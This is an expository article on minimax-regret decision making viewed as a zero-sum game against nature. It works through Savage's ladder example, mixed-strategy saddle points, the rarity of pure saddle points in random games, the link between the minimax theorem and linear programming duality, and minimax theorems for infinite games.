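# Mixed-strategy saddle points when a decision maker minimises regret against nature

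## What game does a decision maker play against nature?

Minimax regret is a rule for choosing between options whose results depend on facts that the decision maker does not know and has no probabilities for. For each option, the decision maker works out how far its result could fall short of the best result they could have achieved if they had known the facts, then picks the option whose largest shortfall is smallest. Economists and statisticians apply the rule to problems such as whether to approve a medical treatment after a small trial.

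The rule can also be described as a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. The decision maker picks an option, and a fictitious opponent called nature picks the facts. The decision maker then loses the shortfall, and nature gains it. A solution is a saddle point, a pair of choices where neither player can gain by changing only their own choice. Often no such pair exists unless the players may choose at random, and these random choices are called mixed strategies.

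### Payoffs and regrets

An act a is an option open to the decision maker, and a state s is a way the world may be. The payoff u(a, s) is the decision maker's utility from act a in state s, measured on a scale that makes it meaningful to average payoffs. Manski (2019), in *Econometrics for Decision Making*, stresses that the list of states is subjective, containing whatever the decision maker believes could occur.

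An example from the statistician Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) will serve throughout. A person about to climb a ladder realises that it may be dangerously defective. Replacing it with a new one means a loss of 1 unit of utility, whatever the old ladder's condition. Using it means a gain of 1 if it is sound and a loss of 10 from injury if it is not.

| Payoff | Ladder defective | Ladder sound |
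|---|---|---|
| Throw it away | −1 | −1 |
| Use it | −10 | +1 |

Neither act dominates the other, since each is better in one of the states. Someone with a probability for the defect could average each row and compare. Without one, a cautious person might look only at the worst entry in each row and choose the act whose worst entry is highest. This is the maximin criterion:

max over a of [ min over s of u(a, s) ]

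The worst entries are −1 and −10, so the maximin choice is to throw the ladder away.

Regret measures the same outcomes from a different zero point, namely the best payoff attainable in the state that obtains:

r(a, s) = [ max over b of u(b, s) ] − u(a, s), where b runs over all the acts

If the ladder is defective, the best payoff is −1, from throwing it away, so throwing it away has regret 0 and using it has regret −1 − (−10) = 9. If the ladder is sound, the best payoff is +1, from using it, so using it has regret 0 and throwing it away has regret 1 − (−1) = 2.

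| Regret | Ladder defective | Ladder sound |
|---|---|---|
| Throw it away | 0 | 2 |
| Use it | 9 | 0 |

The minimax-regret criterion picks the act whose largest regret is smallest:

min over a of [ max over s of r(a, s) ]

If the person must simply pick one of the two acts, throwing the ladder away again minimises the largest regret, which is 2 for that act and 9 for the other. The two criteria agree here only because of the particular numbers. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) includes a warning that people sometimes confuse them, although they lead to the same choice only in special cases. In the ladder example, they lead to different choices once the person can toss a coin or run a test.

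In the older literature, "loss" can mean two different things. Savage used it for regret. He thought the word "regret" was too charged with emotion and likely to suggest that the person always finds out afterwards how much better another choice would have been. Abraham Wald, the founder of statistical decision theory, had already used "loss" for the payoff with its sign reversed, which Savage called negative income.

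### Mixed strategies and the saddle point

A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over a player's options. Savage's illustration is a reader in a rental library who cannot decide between two detective stories and flips a coin. All it takes is a random device that costs next to nothing and has no connection with the state. Write x(a) for the probability that the decision maker gives to act a, and y(s) for the probability that nature gives to state s. The expected regret is then

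R(x, y) = sum over all a and s of x(a) · y(s) · r(a, s)

For someone who maximises expected payoff, mixing never helps, because an average cannot exceed the largest of the numbers that go into it. For someone who wants to hold down the largest expected regret, it can. Suppose the person throws the ladder away with probability 0.9 and uses it with probability 0.1. The expected regret is 0.1 × 9 = 0.9 if the ladder is defective and 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 if it is sound. The larger of these, 1.8, is below the 2 that comes with throwing the ladder away for certain, even though the mixture gives some weight to an act whose regret can reach 9. (The improvement is in the average over the random device. The regret that the person actually incurs is still 0, 2 or 9.)

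Two numbers describe what each side can secure. The upper value is the lowest ceiling that the decision maker can put on expected regret:

min over x of [ max over y of R(x, y) ]

The lower value is the highest floor that nature can put under it:

max over y of [ min over x of R(x, y) ]

The lower value never exceeds the upper, because they are lower and upper bounds on the same quantity. If neither player could randomise, the ladder's upper value would be 2 and its lower value 0. John von Neumann's minimax theorem shows that the two values are equal when both players can randomise and there are finitely many acts and states.

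A saddle point is a pair of strategies, x₀ for the decision maker and y₀ for nature, such that for every x and y

R(x₀, y) ≤ R(x₀, y₀) ≤ R(x, y₀)

At (x₀, y₀), nature cannot raise the expected regret by switching from y₀, and the decision maker cannot lower it by switching from x₀. Savage proves that whenever such a pair exists, the upper and lower values both equal R(x₀, y₀), which is the value of the game, V. Then x₀ is a minimax-regret strategy, and y₀ is a worst-case distribution over states.

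The payoff game, in which nature tries to make the decision maker's payoff small, has a saddle point without any mixing. It is the pair "throw it away" and "defective", with payoff −1, because neither player gains by switching. If the decision maker switches to using the ladder, the payoff drops to −10. If nature switches to a sound ladder, the payoff stays at −1. In the regret game the same pair is not a saddle point, because nature can raise the regret from 0 to 2 by making the ladder sound.

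Once the decision maker has fixed x, the largest expected regret over all of nature's mixtures equals the largest over single states, again because an average cannot exceed its largest term. The minimax-regret criterion can therefore be defined without a distribution over states. Savage wrote that, from the decision maker's side, these distributions are "at worst useless baggage", though he found them useful for solving problems.

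### From parlour games to statistics

The mathematics began with games that people play for money. Von Neumann (1928), in *Zur Theorie der Gesellschaftsspiele*, set out the theory of two-person zero-sum games. Savage notes that Émile Borel had partly anticipated it and was apparently the first to draw attention to mixed strategies in such games. The theory also covers games with many moves, such as poker. A poker player could in principle write down, before the first card is dealt, a plan for every situation that might arise. Each player then makes a single choice from a very large but finite set of plans, so poker can be written as a table of payments like the ladder's.

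Statistical procedures have the same form. A decision rule assigns an act to each possible observation, so a statistician who commits to one before seeing the data has chosen a notebook. According to Giocoli (2011), *From Wald to Savage*, Wald was already recommending in 1939 that statisticians without a prior distribution minimise their maximum risk, meaning their expected loss. The book that von Neumann published with Oskar Morgenstern in 1944 then gave him the idea of treating this problem as a zero-sum game, and a 1945 paper contains the first statistical "game against nature". Wald (1949), *Statistical Decision Functions*, uses theorems about zero-sum games to prove that minimax solutions exist under rather weak conditions. Wald granted that nature can hardly be said to wish to maximise the risk, but held that it was "perhaps not unreasonable" to behave as if it did.

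In Wald's game, the decision maker loses, and nature gains, the negative of the payoff. Savage replaced this quantity with regret in a 1951 review of Wald's 1950 book, and *Comprehensive OOS Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms with Statistical Decision Theory* (2024) traces the minimax-regret criterion to that review. Savage claimed little originality. Wald had treated as typical the problems where the best attainable payoff is zero in every state, and in those problems regret equals the negative of the payoff. Savage had thought the idea was Wald's until Wald, in conversation, called it Savage's invention and said he was tentatively sympathetic to it.

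Lim and Park (2026), in *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions*, describe both games with one formula, in which nature receives c(s) − u(a, s). The term c(s) is zero in the payoff game and the best attainable payoff in state s in the regret game. In the ladder example's payoff game, nature receives 1 in either state if the person throws the ladder away. If the person uses it, nature receives 10 if it is defective and −1 if it is sound. The regret game adds −1 to these amounts when the ladder is defective and +1 when it is sound, so the regrets are 0 and 2 for throwing it away, and 9 and 0 for using it.

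Because c(s) does not depend on the act, for a decision maker who faces one fixed distribution over states, the act with the least expected regret is also the act with the highest expected payoff. Switching from payoffs to regrets does change which states nature would choose. In one of Savage's examples, one of three numbered coins differs in denomination from the other two, and a person must guess whether it is a penny or a dime. A wrong guess costs 8, and a look at one coin costs 1. The person also pays a tax of 10 if the odd coin is a penny and receives a bonus of 20 if it is a dime. No decision affects the tax or the bonus, so they drop out of the regrets. In the payoff game, however, they make every outcome with an odd penny worse than every outcome with an odd dime, so a maximin player guesses "penny" without looking and secures −10.

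### Why a free test cannot save the ladder

Savage's case against the payoff criterion was that it can make evidence worthless, and the ladder was his illustration. Suppose the person can have the ladder tested at no charge. Let e be the probability that the test passes a defective ladder, and suppose for simplicity that it always passes a sound one. The natural decision rule is to use the ladder if it passes and throw it away otherwise. If the ladder is sound, this rule pays +1. If it is defective, the rule pays

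(1 − e) × (−1) + e × (−10) = −1 − 9e

With e at one in a thousand, that comes to −1.009. Throwing the ladder away regardless of the test result gives −1 in both states, so its worst case is better by 0.009. A maximin decision maker therefore discards a ladder that has just passed an excellent test, giving up 2 units if it is sound to gain less than a hundredth of a unit if it is not.

No improvement in the test changes this. If the ladder is defective, both acts yield −1 or less, so no decision rule can have a worst case above −1, and any rule that carries some chance of using a defective ladder has a worst case below −1. Savage concluded that the person will throw the ladder away whatever the tests tend to show. The exception is a test that a defective ladder cannot pass. Following that test ties with discarding the ladder at −1, so the criterion allows either. A maximin decision maker would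 still pay nothing for the test, because it does not improve the worst case.

Minimising the largest expected regret instead favours following the imperfect test. Following it has expected regret 9e = 0.009 if the ladder is defective and 0 if it is sound, while discarding the ladder regardless of the result still has a largest regret of 2. The more accurate the test is, the lower the largest regret of following it.

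Savage found the same fault in a problem from the statisticians Joseph Hodges and Erich Lehmann. A person sees n tosses of a coin whose probability of heads, p, is unknown, names a number g between 0 and 1, and pays a fine of (1 − g)² if the next toss is heads and g² if it is tails. The expected payoff is −(g − p)² − p(1 − p). The second term does not depend on g, and it falls to −1/4 when the coin is fair, so no choice of g can guarantee more than −1/4. Naming one half gives an expected payoff of exactly −1/4 whatever p is, so it is the maximin choice, even after a thousand heads in a row. The regret is just (g − p)². The minimax-regret rule uses the tosses, and its largest regret shrinks towards zero as n grows.

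On these grounds Savage called the criterion based on negative income "utterly untenable for statistics". His claim that regret avoids the problem has held up less well. Parmigiani (1992), in *Minimax, Information and Ultrapessimism*, gave an example in which minimax regret has the fault and the payoff criterion does not, and also showed that a minimax-regret decision maker would never pay for some relevant experiments. Sadler (2012), in *Minimax and the Value of Information*, answered that the two cases are not equally bad. In some problems no experiment has any value under the payoff criterion, whereas one can always devise an experiment that a minimax-regret decision maker would pay for. Sadler adds that even a decision maker with a full set of probabilities will decline to pay for some relevant experiments. A weaker version of Savage's claim therefore survives and is still useful. Regret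 can undervalue particular pieces of evidence, but it does not produce problems like the ladder, where all evidence is worthless.

### What sets a regret game apart

In a general zero-sum game the payments can be any numbers whatever. In a regret game they obey one restriction, which Savage identifies as the only mathematical difference between the two:

min over a of r(a, s) = 0, for every state s

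Regret is the distance from the best payoff in a state, so it is never negative, and at least one act in every state has regret zero. Conversely, any table with no negative entries and a zero in every column is a regret table, because taking the negatives of its entries as payoffs gives those same regrets. The ladder's payoff game does not have a regret table, since nature's payoff is at least 1 whenever the ladder is defective and that column therefore has no zero.

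The restriction applies to single states, not to mixtures of them. If the person knows which state nature has picked, there is always an act with zero regret. If nature makes the ladder equally likely to be defective or sound, throwing it away has an expected regret of 1 and using it has an expected regret of 4.5, so neither act has zero expected regret.

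## When does the regret game have a saddle point in pure strategies?

A regret game has a saddle point in pure strategies only when one act is best in every state. The proof needs only the fact that each state has at least one act with zero regret.

Suppose neither player may randomise. Whatever state nature picks, the decision maker can answer with the best act for that state, which brings the regret down to zero. The highest floor that nature can secure with a single state, the lower pure value, is therefore

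max over s of [ min over a of r(a, s) ] = 0

and this holds however large the regrets in the table are. The lowest ceiling that the decision maker can secure with a single act, the upper pure value, is

min over a of [ max over s of r(a, s) ]

A pure saddle point exists only when the smallest maximum regret over acts equals the largest minimum regret over states. The latter is always zero, because every state has a best act, which carries no regret. Some act must therefore have a maximum regret of zero, and since regret is never negative, that act is a best act in every state.

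Conversely, if some act is best in every state, it forms a saddle point with any state. Nature cannot raise the regret above zero by changing the state, and the decision maker cannot lower it below zero by changing the act. The decision maker can therefore choose the best act without knowing the state. Savage calls a problem in which one act dominates all the others "altogether trivial".

The argument extends to mixed strategies. Suppose the value V is zero. The decision maker's saddle-point strategy then has zero expected regret in every state. Because regret is never negative, each act in the strategy's support must have zero regret in every state, so it must be best in every state. Therefore, if no act is best in every state, V is positive, and nature must mix in every saddle point. If nature gave all its probability to one state, the decision maker could cut the regret from V to zero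 by switching to the best act there, which cannot happen at a saddle point. The decision maker, however, has to mix in some regret games but not in others.

In any zero-sum game, the value with mixed strategies, V, lies between the two pure values (Cosson and Massoulié, 2026, *The value of random zero-sum games*). In a regret game, the lower bound shows only that V is not negative.

### The cycle of best replies

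In the ladder example, no act is best in both states, and the pure values are 2 and 0.

Start with a person who throws the ladder away. Nature's best reply is a sound ladder, which makes the regret 2. Against a sound ladder the person does better to use it, and the regret falls to 0. Nature then does better with a defective ladder, and the regret jumps to 9. The person goes back to throwing the ladder away, the regret is 0 again, and the sequence starts over. (Nobody really takes turns here, since the person chooses once and the ladder is either sound or not. Going round the cycle is just a way of checking that in each of the four pairs one player would gain by switching.)

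In every finite regret game where no act is best in every state, the players' replies to each other never settle. Each reply by the decision maker brings the regret to zero, but every act has positive regret in some state, so nature can always raise it again. Because the table is finite, the replies must eventually repeat.

Savage gives a still smaller example, an even-money bet that pays +1 or −1 if accepted and 0 if refused. If the bet would win, accepting has regret 0 and refusing has regret 1. If it would lose, the regrets are reversed. Both acts have a largest regret of 1, so both attain the upper pure value, and both states attain the lower pure value of 0. Each player therefore has pure strategies that are optimal by the pure-strategy standard, but no pair of them is a saddle point.

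In larger tables, the obstacle is always of this kind. Shapley proved in *Some Topics in Two-Person Games* that if every two-by-two block of a zero-sum table has a pure saddle point, so does the whole table. A table without one must therefore contain two acts and two states that form a block without one.

A version of Shapley's counting argument applies to regret games. Suppose V is positive, and call an act safe in a state if its regret there is below V.

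1. Every state has at least one safe act, namely the one with zero regret. Take a state s with as few safe acts as possible, and let a be one of them.
2. Act a cannot be safe in every state, because choosing it would then keep the largest regret below V. So there is a state t in which a is not safe.
3. State t has at least as many safe acts as s, and a is not among them. Some other act b must therefore be safe in t but not in s.

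| Regret | State s | State t |
|---|---|---|
| Act a | below V | V or more |
| Act b | V or more | below V |

Within this block, the best replies cycle just as they do with the ladder. Across the whole table, they may follow a longer route through other acts and states. *Cycle structure of best-response dynamics in random bimatrix games* (2026) estimates how many such cycles a random zero-sum game has and how long the longest one typically is.

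The cycle also appears when acts and states form a continuum. Che, Li and Luo (2026), in *Learning Against Nature*, consider a person who must form a belief about a yes-or-no question from a signal of unknown reliability. Both answers start out equally likely. The signal points to the right answer with probability π, which lies anywhere between 1/2 (pure noise) and 1 (certainty). The act is the probability a that the person gives to the answer the signal points to. Someone who knew π would set a = π, and the regret from any other belief is

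(π − a)²

If nature picks π = 1, the person sets a = 1 and has no regret. Nature then does better by switching to π = 1/2, the person moves to a = 1/2, and nature returns to π = 1. At the saddle point, nature plays these two extremes with equal probability, while the person chooses the single belief a = 3/4 and has a regret of 1/16 at either extreme. The upper pure value therefore equals V, but the lower pure value is less than V.

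### Why the ladder's payoff game is different

The ladder's payoff game, by contrast, has a pure saddle point at "throw it away" and "defective". The person's best reply to each state is the same in both games because c(s) in Lim and Park's formula does not depend on the act.

Only nature's best replies differ between the regret game and the payoff game. Throwing the ladder away has a payoff of −1 in either state, so in the payoff game nature gains nothing by switching from "defective", and the cycle of best replies stops there.

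Payoff games can also lack a pure saddle point. If throwing away a sound ladder gave a payoff of −1.5 instead of −1, perhaps because the person was fond of it, nature would respond to "throw it away" with a sound ladder, and the players' best responses would cycle. The original payoff game has a pure saddle point because one state is at least as bad as the other whatever the person does. Whenever a payoff game has such a state, that state and the best act in it form a pure saddle point.

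A state can give every act its largest regret only in the trivial case where one act is best in every state. The best act in such a state has zero regret there. Since this is its largest regret, it has zero regret in every state and is therefore best in all of them.

Che and colleagues chose regret over payoffs because the saddle point in the payoff version of their problem involves no learning. Nature would pick pure noise, and the person would ignore the signal. This pair of choices, π = 1/2 and a = 1/2, is a saddle point in pure strategies.

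If the regret game has a pure saddle point, one act is best in every state. That act and the state where its payoff is lowest form a pure saddle point in the payoff game. However, the payoff game can have a pure saddle point when the regret game has none, as the ladder shows.

### How rare pure saddle points are

One way to see how special pure saddle points are is to fill a table with random numbers and work out how often it has one. A. J. Goldman solved this problem in 1957 for tables whose entries are independent draws from the same continuous distribution. As Cover (1966), in *The Probability That a Random Game Is Unfair*, reports the result, a table with m rows and n columns has a pure saddle point with probability

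m! n! / (m + n − 1)!

The formula follows from counting orderings. In a payoff table with acts as rows and states as columns, an entry is a saddle point if it is the lowest in its row and the highest in its column. Its row and column together contain m + n − 1 entries, and all (m + n − 1)! orderings of them are equally likely. The entry is a saddle point in (n − 1)! (m − 1)! of these orderings, because the other n − 1 entries in its row must be larger and the other m − 1 entries in its column must be smaller. At most one of the mn entries can be a saddle point, because all saddle points of a game have the same value and a continuous distribution produces no ties. Adding the mn equal probabilities therefore gives the formula.

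The probability that a random table has a saddle point in pure strategies is 2/3 for two acts and two states, and 3/10 for three of each. Roberts notes in *Nash equilibria of Cauchy-random zero-sum and coordination matrix games* that the choice of continuous distribution does not affect this probability. Cook (2020) checked the formula in *Large matrices rarely have saddlepoints* by simulating 10,000 four-by-three tables. The formula predicts that 1/5 of such tables have a saddle point, and the simulated share was 0.1997.

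Goldman's formula does not apply to regret tables, because their entries are not independent. Each column must contain a zero. But if the payoffs are random in Goldman's sense, the theorem on regret games gives the answer directly. With m acts, a particular act is best in a particular state with probability 1/m, and it is best in all n states with probability (1/m)ⁿ. Any of the m acts could be the one, and no two can be at once, so the probability of a pure saddle point is

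m × (1/m)ⁿ = m¹⁻ⁿ

Alon, Rudov and Yariv (2021), in *Dominance Solvability in Random Games*, show that in a random game with two acts and n states, one act is strictly better than the other in every state with probability (1/2)ⁿ⁻¹. Their result uses only rankings. Rankings are also enough to tell whether a regret game has a pure saddle point, because that depends only on which act is best in each state, not on how much better it is.

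| Acts and states | Payoff game | Regret game |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of each | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| 3 of each | 3/10 | 1/9 |
| 4 of each | 4/35 | 1/64 |
| 5 of each | 5/126 | 1/625 |
| 10 of each | about 1 in 9,200 | 1 in a billion |

A pure saddle point in the regret game guarantees one in the payoff game, so every random problem counted in the last column is also counted in the middle one. The difference between the columns is therefore the share of problems that, like the ladder, have a pure saddle point in payoffs but none in regrets. This share is 1/6 for two acts and two states, and 17/90, or about 19%, for three of each.

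For large n × n tables, *Cycle structure of best-response dynamics in random bimatrix games* approximates Goldman's formula as 2√π n^(3/2) / 4ⁿ, so adding one act and one state cuts the probability to roughly a quarter. The probability for regret tables falls faster, and going from nine acts and nine states to ten of each divides it by about 23.

Swapping the numbers of acts and states doesn't change the result of Goldman's formula, but it does change the result of the regret formula. A regret game has a pure saddle point with probability 1/16 if there are four acts and three states, but 1/27 if there are three acts and four states. With two acts and ten states the probability is 1/512, compared with 1/10 for ten acts and two states. The results differ because each extra state is another in which the same act must be best, while an extra act only adds a competitor in each existing state.

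Pure saddle points are scarce in random zero-sum games because the players' interests conflict. Roberts compares these games with ones in which the two players' payoffs are independent. Those games have on average exactly one pair of pure strategies from which neither player gains by deviating alone, whatever the size of the table. If the players' payoffs are identical, a ten-by-ten game has more than five such pairs on average.

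Most random zero-sum games also have no pure solution. When the entries follow a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails, Roberts's formula implies that a three-by-three game has a 0.6 probability of requiring both players to mix two pure strategies and a 0.1 probability of requiring them to mix all three. For large square games with normally distributed entries, Cosson and Massoulié cite simulations from the 1980s in which optimal strategies used about half of the pure strategies. These results assume independent entries, so they do not apply directly to regret tables.

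In real decision problems, an act that does well in one state often does well in similar states, so an act that is best everywhere is more likely than the formula, which assumes random draws, suggests. But people tend to drop problems with such an act before any analysis begins. If an analyst strikes out, one at a time, every act that some remaining act equals or beats in every state, only one act will be left if the regret game had a pure saddle point. When two or more acts are left, none of them is best everywhere, so V is positive and nature has to mix.

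## What does the minimax theorem add once mixing is allowed?

If no act is best in every state, any saddle point of the regret game must involve mixing. Von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that such a saddle point exists whenever there are finitely many acts and states. It states that

min over x of [ max over y of R(x, y) ] = max over y of [ min over x of R(x, y) ]

The left side is the upper value, the right side is the lower value, and both equal V. Kempthorne (2016), in *Minimax Procedures*, gives the statistician's version: with finitely many states and decision rules, a minimax rule and a least favourable prior exist, each is a best reply to the other, and the expected loss when both are used is V.

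### The two linear programs

A linear program asks for the largest or smallest value of a weighted sum of variables, subject to constraints that are also weighted sums. The decision maker's problem has this form. They look for a mixture x with the lowest ceiling v on expected regret:

minimise v, subject to

sum over a of x(a) · r(a, s) ≤ v, for every state s

sum over a of x(a) = 1, with every x(a) ≥ 0

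One constraint per state is enough, because a mixture of states only averages these sums. Nature looks for a mixture y with the highest floor w:

maximise w, subject to

sum over s of y(s) · r(a, s) ≥ w, for every act a

sum over s of y(s) = 1, with every y(s) ≥ 0

In the ladder example, the decision maker's ceiling v must satisfy 9 · x(use) ≤ v and 2 · x(throw away) ≤ v. Nature's floor w must satisfy 2 · y(sound) ≥ w and 9 · y(defective) ≥ w.

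No floor can exceed any ceiling, a result called weak duality. Averaging nature's constraints with the weights x gives R(x, y) ≥ w, and averaging the decision maker's constraints with the weights y gives R(x, y) ≤ v. Strong duality is the theorem that if both programs have solutions that meet their constraints, then both have optimal solutions, with equal values. Both programs have such solutions here, since any x works with a high enough ceiling and any y works with a floor of zero. The minimax theorem follows at once, as von Stengel (2022) explains in *Zero-Sum Games and Linear Programming Duality*.

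### Why the two optimal values are equal

That proof relies entirely on strong duality. For regret tables, the standard proof of strong duality is short enough to give in full.

Assume that no act is best in every state, since otherwise there is a pure saddle point and nothing to prove. Then every ceiling v is positive, and the decision maker's constraints can be divided by it. Writing p(a) for x(a)/v, the weights p(a) add up to 1/v, so a low ceiling means a large sum. The same step works for nature with q(s) = y(s)/w. The programs become

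maximise the sum of p(a), subject to: sum over a of p(a) · r(a, s) ≤ 1 for every s

minimise the sum of q(s), subject to: sum over s of q(s) · r(a, s) ≥ 1 for every a

with no negative weights. (For a general game, von Stengel first adds a constant to every payoff to make them all positive. This leaves the players' best replies unchanged and shifts the value by the constant. A regret table does not need it.)

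By weak duality, the sum of the p(a) is at most the sum of the q(s). The remaining step is to find p and q for which the two sums are equal.

1. Suppose there are none. Farkas's lemma applies to any system of linear inequalities in non-negative variables that has no solution. It guarantees that some non-negative multiples of the inequalities add up to a contradiction, in which a quantity that cannot be negative is at most some negative number.
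2. Here the lemma yields non-negative weights P(a) and Q(s) and a number t ≥ 0 such that the sum over a of P(a) · r(a, s) is at most t for every s, the sum over s of Q(s) · r(a, s) is at least t for every a, and the Q(s) add up to less than the P(a).
3. If t is positive, dividing all the weights by t gives solutions to the two programs that violate weak duality.
4. If t is zero, then P(a) · r(a, s) is zero for every act and state. But every act has positive regret somewhere, so every P(a) is zero, and the Q(s) would have to add up to less than zero. That is impossible too.

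So p and q with equal sums exist. Let V be 1 divided by that sum. Multiplying p and q by V turns them back into mixtures. The decision maker's mixture then has an expected regret of at most V in every state, and every act has an expected regret of at least V against nature's mixture.

For the ladder, the largest possible weights are 1/2 for throwing it away and 1/9 for using it. They add up to 11/18, so V is 18/11, or about 1.64. The person throws the ladder away with probability 9/11 and uses it with probability 2/11. Under nature's mixed strategy, the ladder is sound with probability 9/11 and defective with probability 2/11.

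The connection between linear programming and the minimax theorem dates from October 1947, when George Dantzig explained his early ideas on linear programming to von Neumann. Von Neumann responded with a lecture on duality, which Dantzig remembered as "eye-popping", and conjectured that duality was equivalent to the minimax theorem. Deriving duality from the minimax theorem proved harder than the reverse. Dantzig's 1951 proof needs an extra assumption, and von Stengel shows that this assumption is strong enough to prove duality without the minimax theorem. Adler repaired the argument in 2013, and von Stengel gives a more direct proof.

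### What a saddle point proves on its own

Someone who already has a saddle point does not need the theorem. Suppose that neither player can gain by deviating alone from (x₀, y₀). Then

upper value ≤ max over y of R(x₀, y) = R(x₀, y₀) = min over x of R(x, y₀) ≤ lower value

The lower value never exceeds the upper, so all of these quantities are equal. Savage's proof does not require the function to be linear or the number of strategies to be finite.

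In the ladder example, checking the saddle point takes four multiplications. The person's mixture has an expected regret of 9 × 2/11 = 18/11 if the ladder is defective and 2 × 9/11 = 18/11 if it is sound. Against nature's mixture, throwing the ladder away has an expected regret of 2 × 9/11 = 18/11 and using it has one of 9 × 2/11 = 18/11. This proves that the upper and lower values are both 18/11 without relying on von Neumann's theorem. Savage found the algorithms of his day awkward and recommended, in practice, guessing a pair of strategies from whatever clues the problem offers and then verifying the guess.

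Once mixing is allowed, the minimax theorem guarantees that a saddle point exists. The proof above shows that the strategies p and q exist by ruling out the alternative, but it does not identify them. Finding them in a large table requires a separate algorithm.

A saddle point exists if and only if the upper and lower values are equal, the decision maker has a strategy that attains the upper value, and nature has one that attains the lower value. The displayed chain proves the "only if" direction. For the converse, suppose both values equal V, x₀ keeps the expected regret at or below V whatever nature does, and y₀ keeps it at or above V whatever the decision maker does. If the players use x₀ and y₀, the expected regret must be exactly V. Neither can gain by switching, because the other's strategy rules out anything better than V.

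### Any minimax-regret strategy goes with any worst-case distribution

That argument holds even if x₀ and y₀ were found separately. So if the upper and lower values are equal, any minimax-regret strategy forms a saddle point with any worst-case distribution. Games with partly shared interests lack this property. For example, two drivers are safe if both keep left or both keep right, but a driver who keeps left will crash into one who keeps right.

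The coin problem from Hodges and Lehmann has many worst-case distributions. If the person sees a single toss, the minimax-regret rule is to estimate the coin's probability of heads, p, as 3/4 after heads and 1/4 after tails. The expected regret is then 1/16 whatever the value of p. Hoff (2013) points out in *Minimax estimation* that the best reply to a distribution over p depends only on its first n + 1 moments, where n is the number of tosses. With one toss, any distribution with mean 1/2 and variance 1/8 is therefore a worst case. Nature could set p to 0, 1/2 or 1 with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, or to one of two equally likely values close to 0.15 and 0.85. The same rule forms a saddle point with either distribution, so the decision maker doesn't need to know which one nature is using.

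Interchangeability does not extend to every best reply. Against nature's mixture in the ladder game, always throwing the ladder away and always using it both have an expected regret of 18/11, so both are best replies. Neither is a minimax-regret strategy, because their largest regrets are 2 and 9, both above 18/11. *Existence of Maximin Priors and Statistical Minimax Theorems* (Delatte, 2026) makes the same point about statistical rules. Every minimax rule is a best reply to the worst-case prior, but a best reply to that prior need not be minimax unless it is the only best reply.

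### One theorem for regrets and payoffs

The theorem covers the payoff game as well as the regret game, because the benchmark c(s) in Lim and Park's formula depends only on the state. When both players mix, nature's expected receipt is

[ sum over s of y(s) · c(s) ] − [ sum over a and s of x(a) · y(s) · u(a, s) ]

The benchmarks appear only in the first sum, which is linear in y and does not involve x. The expression is therefore still linear in each player's mixture when the other's is fixed, so von Neumann's minimax theorem applies whatever the benchmarks are.

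The saddle points can still differ, as they do for the ladder. A benchmark that was the same in every state would add a constant to every payoff and leave the saddle points unchanged.

Setting the benchmark state by state, before any averaging, changes how much regret an action has. Suppose nature's mixture makes the ladder equally likely to be defective or sound. Someone who knew only this mixture would do best to throw the ladder away, for a payoff of −1, while someone who knew the state would average 0. Throwing the ladder away therefore has an expected regret of 1 against the state-by-state benchmark, but no regret against the best expected payoff for someone who knows only the mixture.

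Savage considers measuring regret against the best reply to nature's mixture y, and shows that this leaves the upper value V and the minimax-regret strategies unchanged, since the new benchmark agrees with the original whenever nature picks a single state. But it removes the saddle point. Every mixture has a best reply, which has zero regret, so the lower value is zero while the upper value is still V. The minimax theorem does not apply because the new benchmark is not linear in y.

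### Infinitely many acts or states

Many decision problems have a continuum of acts or states, and there may then be no lowest ceiling on expected regret. In that case the upper value is the limit that ever lower ceilings approach, and the lower value is likewise the limit of nature's floors. Whether the two values are equal, and whether any strategy attains them, depends on further conditions.

Glicksberg (1952), in *A Further Generalization of the Kakutani Fixed Point Theorem*, shows that a saddle point in mixed strategies exists if both sets of pure strategies are compact (for sets of real numbers, closed and bounded) and regret is a continuous function of the act and the state. The proof assigns to each pair of mixtures the set of all pairs that are best replies to it. A fixed-point theorem then shows that some pair belongs to its own set, which means that its two mixtures are best replies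 to each other.

Compactness ensures that any limit of a player's mixtures is still a probability distribution over the available strategies. Without it, probability could shift towards infinity or a missing endpoint. Continuity ensures that the expected regret at the limit is the limit of the expected regrets, so best replies exist and a limit of best replies is also a best reply. The belief problem from Che and colleagues meets both conditions, since the reliability π and the belief a both lie between 1/2 and 1 and the regret (π − a)² is continuous.

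Sion (1958), in *On General Minimax Theorems*, asks for less and concludes less. In Sion's theorem, the upper and lower values are equal if four conditions hold:

- Both strategy sets are convex, so that a player who has two strategies also has everything on the line between them.
- At least one of the sets is compact.
- For any fixed strategy of nature and any number c, the decision maker's strategies with regret at most c form a convex set, and for any fixed strategy of the decision maker, so do nature's strategies with regret at least c.
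- As the decision maker's strategies approach a limit, the regret does not jump up there, and as nature's strategies approach a limit, it does not jump down.

The third condition means that a compromise between two strategies is never worse for a player than the worse of the two. It fails in the belief problem if nature must pick a single reliability. Against a = 3/4, both π = 1/2 and π = 1 give a regret of 1/16, but the compromise π = 3/4 gives none. If nature can mix, the condition holds because a mixture of two distributions has an expected regret equal to the average of theirs. The condition holds for the person even without mixing, because (π − a)² is convex in a.

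To show that the last condition is necessary, Sion gives an example that happens to be a regret game. Both players pick a number between 0 and 1. The regret is 0 if the decision maker picks 0 and nature's number is below 1/2, or if the decision maker picks 1 and nature's number is 1/2 or more. Otherwise it is 1. Every state has an act with no regret, so the lower value is 0. Every act has regret 1 in some state, so the upper value is 1. The only condition that fails concerns nature's limits. Against a decision maker who picks 1, nature's regret is 1 for every number below 1/2 but drops to 0 at 1/2 itself. (If the players can randomise over their numbers, the value is 1/2. Sion's theorem is about whatever strategy sets one starts with, mixed or not.)

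Without compactness, a game can lack a value even when both players can randomise. In an example from Wald, each player names a positive integer and the higher number wins. Aspect and Ewerhart (2026), in *Finite Approximations of the Sion–Wolfe Game*, list it among the early examples of games without a value. Let a win pay 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. A decision maker who knew nature's number could always win, so their regret is 0 for a win, 1 for a draw and 2 for a loss. Whatever mixture the decision maker uses, nature can almost certainly win by naming a large enough number, and the decision maker can do the same against any mixture nature uses. The upper value is therefore 2 and the lower value is 0.

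Neither difficulty arises with finitely many acts and states, because the sets of possible mixtures are then closed and bounded, and expected regret is continuous and linear in each side's mixture.

### A game with no value

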